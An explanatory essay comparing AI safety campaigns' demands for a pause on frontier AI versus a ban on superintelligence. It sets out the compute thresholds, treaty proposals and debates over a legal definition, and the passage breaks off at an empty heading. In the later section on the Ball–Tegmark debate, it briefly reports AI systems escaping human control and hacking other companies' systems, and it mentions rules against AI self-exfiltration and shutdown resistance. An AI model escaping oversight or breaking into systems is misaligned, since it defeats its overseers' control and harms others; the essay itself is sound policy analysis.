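# "Ban superintelligence" or "pause AI": what the AI safety movement should ask for

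## Where the two demands came from

Since 2023, campaign groups, scientists and politicians have asked governments to stop, or at least slow, the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. They all fear that AI companies will build systems too capable for people to control, but they disagree about what to ask for. Some want a law or treaty that bans superintelligence, a future kind of system, and leaves the rest of AI alone. Others want companies to stop training stronger general-purpose models now, even if those models are far from superintelligence. A larger and looser group wants limited rules that let development continue. One example is California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 and which doesn't require any company to stop training models. According to the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*,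 the law requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents.

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit many examples of text, images or other data. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Engineers call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has described total training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a system is. Several proposals therefore include a compute threshold, a legal limit on the FLOP used to train a model.

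Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all of them, so it would beat the best people at persuasion, hacking and political strategy as well as at mathematics and coding. Campaigners word the definition of superintelligence differently, which affects what a ban would cover.

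In this dispute, a pause is a halt to training general models above some level until stated safety conditions hold. A prohibition is a legal bar on developing a defined kind of system, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. The two terms overlap a good deal, since a prohibition with such a condition is also temporary. In practice, the demands differ in which systems they cover and how soon they would constrain developers.

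### A pause letter and a warning

The demand for a pause reached a wide public before the demand for a ban. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

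The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks, audits, and liability for harm. So the best-known demand for a pause came with the more limited demands that people now often contrast with it. The letter set a minimum of six months for the pause but did not fix what would come after. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident the effects would be good, but they did not make that confidence, or the finished protocols, a condition for starting again.

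Two and a half years after the call, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded it. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.

Some of the people most worried about AI had refused to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why in TIME on 29 March 2023. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought the key issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, not "human-competitive" intelligence, the letter's phrase. He also wrote that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate them in advance. His objection is a reason to focus on preventing superintelligence, but also a reason not to wait until it is visibly close.

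Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a much shorter statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, presented a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) contrasted that complaint with his willingness to sign a 22-word statement with hardly any nuance. The likelier explanation for his signing is that the statement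 named a danger without saying what anyone should do about it, so it committed him to nothing.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the pause letter did lasting damage. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad it existed, and he now says he was wrong to be glad. In his view, the letter weakened the extinction statement, and opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they all wanted to stop everything at once. He took part in the argument and doesn't measure these effects, but his account helps explain why people who fear superintelligence may avoid the word "pause".

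### The campaign groups choose their demands

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers later demonstrated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and, in May 2024, in thirteen countries at once. PauseAI's *About Us* gives the members' shared aim as pausing frontier AI (the most advanced models) until "we can prove it's safe" and keep it under democratic control.

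PauseAI kept the structure of the March letter but replaced the six-month limit with a condition. In October 2024, it proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). It added that nobody should ever train such systems if the safety problem turns out to be unsolvable, so the pause could be permanent. Four months later, the GPT-4 threshold was already dated, and PauseAI (2025) dropped it from the headline demand, asking instead for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems".

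PauseAI is nonetheless trying to prevent superintelligence. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group's funding appeal, gives the goal as humanity not building superintelligent systems unless it knows how to keep them safe and under control. The group calls the pause its "public ask" and an instrument for reaching that goal. It chose the pause because it would gain time most directly and is simple enough to organise a movement around. PauseAI and the groups that ask for a ban on superintelligence therefore differ less over the danger than over where a government should intervene.

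ControlAI, a group based in London, campaigned explicitly against superintelligence. In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a phased plan that first aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. To do this, the plan would also restrict precursors to superintelligence, such as automated AI research. The group's current public message is much simpler. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, repeats the experts' comparison of AI with nuclear war and calls for "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI", in effect adding a demand that the May 2023 warning left out.

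MIRI reached the same position through research. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, describes it as a Berkeley nonprofit, founded in 2000, that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In early 2024, MIRI announced a shift towards policy and public outreach in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader who welcomed the change summarised the reasoning in a comment, saying that researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and that if alignment work cannot go faster, work on making AI more capable has to go slower. MIRI now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

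In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and they mean the title literally. Because they think one developer anywhere would be enough to kill everyone, MIRI asks for a halt that binds every country.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, made a different request on 22 October 2025 in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's operative text is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Statement gives no date or compute threshold and does not specify who would judge whether either condition holds.

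The Statement also does not define superintelligence. A short context paragraph above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026 on the institute's website, uses a looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed badly at some would count as superintelligence under the announcement's definition but not under the one above the Statement. This difference hardly matters in an open letter, but it would matter in a statute.

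A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected to the conditions, asking whether any technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met them. The reader suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. The objection seems strongest against the demand for public buy-in, since people have usually accepted a technology after living with it, if at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, guessed that the drafters meant the safety condition as a concession to sceptics. Some sceptics did not take it that way, including the policy writer Dean Ball, who called the Statement counterproductive.

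The Statement's most unusual feature is its list of signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the musician will.i.am. According to the institute's newsletter, seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed, as did researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

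The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this time. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Altman and Amodei among the missing, along with Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies and that none accepted. He sees this as useful because, in his view, the extinction statement had grouped people who want to win a race to superintelligence with people who want no race, and the new text separates them.

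Signatures came quickly at first and then slowed. The institute reported more than 15,000 on the first day and almost 65,000 by about the end of October 2025. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaigning group Ekō. Another page of the institute's website gives 134,015. The institute does not explain the difference, so the lower figure is safer to use.

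### A ban that may or may not bind today

Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, argues that it goes further than the 2023 extinction statement because it calls on governments to forbid something. He thinks it asks for less than that year's pause letter, since it leaves ordinary AI alone and does not seek a halt now. He reads it as saying roughly that, under anything like present conditions, nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that the loudest critics expect no superintelligence for years, so if they are right, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

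The argument works against those critics, but it makes the ban's starting date depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Hardin's announcement put leading experts' estimates at under ten years, and someone who expects superintelligence much sooner should expect the ban to take effect much sooner. The word "development" can also be read more broadly. The institute writes that many leading companies say their goal is to build superintelligence, and if pursuing that goal counts as developing it, the ban would already cover their work. Semafor read the petition in roughly this way, as a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

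Signatories did not agree on a label either. In the announcement, Tegmark said experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. A couple who had held off from earlier "pause AI" appeals signed this one. Their *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as a call for a pause on developing superintelligence. Soares signed too. Mowshowitz reports that Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences".

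Since then the two demands have tended to appear together. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its text, in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the prohibition but requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the Statement has "will be done". The older wording is stricter, since a company in a hurry might ignore a safe method even if one existed. The petition in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* uses a third wording, a "global slowdown". In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under verifiable rules (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). On 3 September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt in *Pause AI Development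 NOW* (2026). Twenty days later he presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

The table sets out the main demands by what they would stop, and for how long.

| Demand | What stops | From when | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | At least six months |
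| PauseAI, February 2025 version | Training of the most powerful general models | Now, in single countries first if need be | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Superintelligence and its precursors | Now | 20 years, in the plan's first phase |
| MIRI | Progress towards superintelligence, in every country | As soon as governments agree | Developers can build it safely |
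| Statement, Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date given | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Limited rules, such as Senate Bill 53 | Nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply |

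## What each proposal would stop

ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI have each turned their demand into detailed rules, which differ less than their slogans do. MIRI asks for a ban on superintelligence, yet it would set a lower cap on ordinary training than PauseAI would. ControlAI and PauseAI use the same compute threshold, but above it ControlAI would require a licence, while PauseAI would stop the work.

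### ControlAI's prohibitions and licences

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, which has the 20-year aim, governments would pass national laws and create new institutions. In the second, they would set up international bodies so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In the third, they would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

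Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number "a forcing function" because planners have to check whether a whole set of measures would hold for that long, not just whether each one helps a little. He also thinks new institutions take about that long to build, and said that people who know how slowly they form tend to find 20 years too short.

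ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for individual governments, contains four prohibitions that would apply to models of any size:

- No AI system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- No AI system may be able to escape its designated computing environment.
- No AI system may improve or develop other AI systems.
- Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, a robust argument that it won't use the capabilities that worry the regulator.

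If a developer broke these rules, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a data centre would need one to run at more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A third licence would cover applications of a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability. The largest data centre allowed without a licence would have roughly the computing power of 100 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti compares this kind of delay to "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a cheat would need to build a weapon.

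A later summary, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, lists a ban on the "deliberate development" of superintelligence, bans on dangerous capabilities and precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies prove a system is safe before running it, and licensing. Because the first ban covers only "deliberate" development, it might not apply to a company that built superintelligence by accident or called its project something else. The plan therefore relies heavily on the precursor bans to stop such companies.

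The ban on AI improving AI would interfere most with how companies work now. Under Miotti's proposal, one "found system" may not improve another. This is his term for a program that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. His clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development would be fine, and the rule doesn't cover using AI to design chips. Courts would decide unclear cases.

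A reader of the plan's summary asked whether "found system" describes nearly every useful AI product, including ChatGPT. It does, but the rule restricts only one use of these products. The public could still use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's engineers could not use it to build its successor. That is still a heavy restriction, because developers already use AI for most software tasks, as Leahy and Alfour write in their ControlAI article *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* Another reader expected the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful.

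Leahy and Alfour want every country to ban superintelligence without waiting for others. But they would restrict precursors, including computing power and existing AI systems, only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. Precursors have military, scientific and economic uses, so in their view a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier brief, which would have individual governments immediately forbid AI from improving AI, and with ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would restrict precursors in Britain. If the United States followed the article and no international agreement took effect, its only new rule would be a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built.

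### MIRI's limit on training

MIRI starts from the same goal but would stop far more. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher described the idea as a global treaty "to pause AI development short of superintelligence". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full proposal, which would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

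Developers have already passed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using models like these because the agreement targets new training. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high could do enormous harm.

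*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Any new training of a model older than the treaty would count as post-training, so a company could adjust its current chatbot but could not use much compute to strengthen it. Any unauthorised run above the limits would also count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

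To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the AI chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The draft gives countries 120 days to arrange this. Inspectors could then use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model.

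MIRI would also restrict research. The draft covers better methods for building frontier models, ways to train AI on scattered or consumer computers, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international agency would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Enforcement would still be intrusive. Inspectors would interview researchers, and under the draft they could also monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research.

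The two texts differ on who is in charge. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft has a 15-seat council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, while Scher and colleagues begin with a council of the United States and China and let it grow. Under the draft, the agency's head could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A two-thirds vote could exempt medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Against a country that broke the rules or never signed, members would normally start with sanctions and could use sabotage or military force against its AI hardware as a last resort.

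Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They expect this could take decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their plan. Governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. Countries would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and officials could abuse the monitoring. Because the chips would still exist, a country that withdrew might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it now. They are less sure it would work later, because it depends on stronger AI needing huge training runs, and developers have begun to find other ways to improve models, such as letting them calculate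 for longer before they answer.

### PauseAI's line around general models

PauseAI also wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval to start new training runs above a certain size, for example one billion parameters, and to release models. Nobody could train a general model above a higher threshold unless its safety "can be guaranteed".

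In October 2024, PauseAI set its threshold at "more powerful than GPT-4". A model crossed it if it had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The February 2025 text has a new headline, "the most powerful general AI systems", but keeps the first two tests. The third is now an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. These rules cover far more than the few leading models that the new headline suggests.

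The February 2025 text seems to have remained the current version, since a copy of the page that AI for Less Suffering captured in April 2026 still had "Getting to a Treaty", a section introduced in that text. In its 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group describes its demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development".

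The pause would not be total, because PauseAI wants a way to approve certain training runs. In *Mitigating pause failures*, it cites as one reason some critics' objection that researchers need to build AI to learn how to make it safe. PauseAI also supports pausing improvements in computing hardware, so that companies don't leap ahead with far better chips when they restart.

### Four systems under the three texts

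The table applies the rules to four systems. The general model in the third row takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is somewhat stronger than the chatbot in the second.

| System | ControlAI, policy brief | Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | PauseAI, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image classifier | Allows it with a safety case, which should be easy to make | Allows it, with no approval needed below 10²² FLOP | Exempts it from the pause as narrow AI |
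| Chatbot already on sale | Allows it only with a safety case | Allows it, on monitored chips | Allows it |
| Somewhat stronger general model | Allows it with a licence and a safety case, if it stays below human level in general tasks | Stops it | Stops it until developers can guarantee safety |
| Agent that automates AI research | Stops it at any size | Stops it above 10²⁴ FLOP, and restricts the research it would do | Stops it if it is a general model that meets one of the three tests |

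The second row shows, surprisingly, that an existing chatbot has less protection under ControlAI's brief than under the two texts that demand a wider halt, because the brief's safety-case rule has no exception for products already on sale. PauseAI's proposal is weakest in the last row because it has no specific rule against automated AI research, so a small, specialised agent might escape the pause.

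A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it. If the ban sets its limit far enough below superintelligence, it also stops the general models in between, which makes it a pause in practice. MIRI's agreement does this, with a compute limit one-tenth of PauseAI's. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no such limit, so its effect today depends on how a government interprets "development".

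ControlAI's rules would let a licensed developer keep building stronger general models, but two of the rules would make that hard. One is the requirement for a safety case. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that developers could in principle set reliable bounds on what a general system can do, but that nobody has done it yet. A strict regulator who agreed with him could not approve any new general model. A lenient one might accept narrower evidence, such as proof that a model's training data contained no chemistry.

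The other is the ban on hacking. Leahy and Alfour describe Claude Mythos, a general model from Anthropic, as already superhuman at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Read literally, ControlAI's list would forbid a model that exists today. Its ban would therefore amount to a pause on leading general models if governments enforced the precursor rules strictly and immediately, but not if they waited for an international agreement on precursors, as Leahy and Alfour advise.

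### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed compute limit allows models that would originally have needed *g*ᵗ times as much. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, or 27 times over three years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate about sixfold a year, or 216 times over the same period.

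If algorithms kept improving at the faster rate, then after three years developers could stay within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and train a model that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, or about 43 times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. So unless someone lowered it, even the strictest of the three limits could allow models stronger than gpt-oss-120B within three years.

Regulators could lower the limit each year, but then they would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. A set of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, needs about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than four days, or in about four weeks if the gains were threefold. An essay in Persuasion suggests that within a few years superintelligence might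 take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

MIRI wants to restrict research, a step Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea", mainly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train AI. Sudden jumps might come without the warning that steady progress would give. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. PauseAI suggests limits on publishing efficient algorithms and on advances in hardware.

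A test of ability avoids part of the problem because it applies however little compute a model took to train. Miotti wants regulators to compare AI with remote workers, and to treat a model that outperforms them as if it had crossed the compute threshold. PauseAI's MMLU test works in a similar way, but it stops more models each year, because smaller and more ordinary models pass its fixed score of 86% as training needs less compute. The same trend means that a fixed compute limit stops fewer models each year.

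### Where to stop when nobody can see the line

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that nobody knows where the dangerous line lies, so the world should stop first. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can't reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, and that going too far could be irreversible. Stopping late would also need harsher rules, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

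The proposed limits vary widely, which supports the claim that nobody knows. Anthony Aguirre, who also wants to prevent superintelligence, gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example limit in *Keep the Future Human*. That is a thousand times MIRI's figure and a hundred times PauseAI's.

Miotti agrees that nobody can draw the line yet. If people could measure intelligence, he says, they could find the dangerous level, subtract a safety margin and stop there. Until then he would ban the activities that lead to superintelligence and leave the rest of AI alone. He expects AI short of superintelligence to transform work and education within five to ten years. His examples of safe systems include a cancer scanner and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

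Those examples don't count against a pause, though, because PauseAI also exempts narrow AI. The main loss from a pause would be the next generation of general models, which would help programmers and mathematicians, among many others. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt means giving up such benefits.

Miotti's distinction also gets harder to maintain as general models improve. He wants to compare AI with remote workers because an AI as competent as a person could do AI research as well as a person. By that reasoning, a good enough general model is a precursor, and a law can't ban the ability without banning the model. A targeted ban would still allow general models well below that level, but as models approach it, ControlAI and PauseAI would have to stop much the same systems.

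The case for stopping first has a different weakness because it depends on who stops. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to begin now, though it doesn't expect them to hold out for long unless others join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think the safety research could take decades, so even people who are sure that developers should stop now need other countries to stop too.

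## Whether a law can define superintelligence

Dean Ball thinks a ban on superintelligence would face a problem long before anyone had to persuade China to join it, because a legislature would first have to define superintelligence. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and in 2025 was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He made the argument in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

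### Ball's argument and the proofs of 2026

Ball said that a ban on superintelligence would need a law, just as regulating aircraft and medicines does, and that the law would have to define superintelligence. He expects lawmakers to choose a definition that forbids AI that people want. His example was a system that has largely solved mathematics, has sped up several sciences, and writes code and reasons about law better than anyone. It would also accelerate AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He feared that in practice lawmakers would simply ban the model two versions ahead of the current one, for example by allowing GPT-6 but banning GPT-7.

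Ball also thinks a ban would concentrate power. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by theory alone, so someone would have to build at least large parts of it in a confined setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that. He considers such a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one run by governments, dangerous in itself.

Part of his example happened years early. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mathematics still has open problems, but Samuel Hammond, of the think tank where Ball worked at the time of the debate, writes in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*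 (2026) that leading models now make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars.

Ball's forecast about safety looks weaker. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged in the weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. No one lost control of a country, but these systems were not harmless.

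His point about definitions is too strong if it means that every definition would cover the mathematical system. The Statement on Superintelligence describes AI that beats all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and an AI that was superb at mathematics and programming but poor at politics or persuasion would not fit that description. Lawmakers might set a lower threshold, though, as the first American attempt in 2026 did.

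### Asking for a ban before defining it

Tegmark replied that the law would be easy to write and needn't mention superintelligence. If credible experts thought a system could cause harm, its maker would have to convince a regulator that people could keep it under control, or that it wouldn't teach terrorists to make bioweapons. He compared this with nuclear power, where a company can't start building until it has calculated that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

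He also used the example of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A special rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop the next drug, which might damage the kidneys, so regulators make companies measure all the side effects. (Tegmark spoke of American victims. Most were in fact outside the United States, because the US regulator held back approval at the time, which makes it a better example for him.)

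Ball answered that Tegmark had replaced the ban with a licensing regime, and Tegmark didn't dispute this. Ball also doubted that licensing would work. Aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash, and he asked what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. He expects that a regulator with such broad authority would face demands that AI not put anyone out of work, and that established industries would use the regulator against new technology. But he accepted that extreme risks can justify rules beyond the threat of lawsuits, since the damages from a pandemic would exceed any company's assets.

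If nobody can meet Tegmark's standards for a licence, they would work as a ban on superintelligence. The law would still need a definition, because someone has to decide which systems need a licence, and "plausible experts" will disagree. ControlAI's brief proposes a compute threshold, which is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger.

When the Statement came out, Tegmark had defended it differently, arguing that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". According to Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement on similar grounds to Tegmark, arguing that a vague declaration lets people see how many others share a goal, and that they can work out specific plans afterwards. He also asked why even the kind of ban Ball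 feared would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball then conceded that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. The monopoly he described also depends on that condition, since somebody would have to work towards superintelligence during the ban to meet it, and a permanent ban would not require that work.

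Alexander's defence works for a petition, but a bill has to contain the rules. Drafters also can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", which is getting looser. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency revised eight days later, applies the term to the agency's own AI testing and guidelines. Hammond uses it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions". By Hammond's definition, superintelligence already exists, and a ban on it would take products off the market.

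### The problem with waiting for the outcome

Some campaigners define the banned system by its result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a rule can't take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. The word "could" would let a court act earlier, but a prosecutor would need evidence of what the system might do. If the law lists no features to test for, only the catastrophe would prove that the ban covered the system.

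The lawyer would copy nuclear treaties, which use measurable quantities rather than banning "weapons that might end humanity". Examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An AI law could similarly ban systems that can copy themselves without help, gather resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. A company that broke the ban would be liable regardless of intent, as exporters of restricted software already are.

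Ordinary criminal law has vague boundaries too, for example between murder and manslaughter, but society survives a wrong verdict. The lawyer expects AI companies to treat a vague ban the way multinationals treat tax law, barely complying with its wording while defeating most of its purpose. The nuclear comparison is limited because inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed unit for measuring deception. The comparison is still useful for testing whether an official could apply the definitions in the two bills of 2026 before a system does anything terrible.

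### The British bill

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by its capability to neutralise human authorities. ControlAI drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI says the draft would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict precursors, and commit the country to lead negotiations on an international agreement.

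This definition describes the danger directly. A lawmaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and a system that only proved theorems would not fit that description. Because the definition is based on capability, the law could also apply before a system attacked anyone, so the bill avoids the worst of the problem with outcome-based definitions.

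Testing is harder, because nobody can safely check whether an AI could defeat a government by letting it try. Officials would have to infer the answer from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion or resistance to shutdown, and a developer could always argue that these abilities don't amount to being able to neutralise the state. In practice, the law would have to rely mainly on the restrictions on precursors.

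Lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign introduced the bill in 2026. It is not law, and such bills rarely pass in Britain without government backing.

### The American bill, before and after

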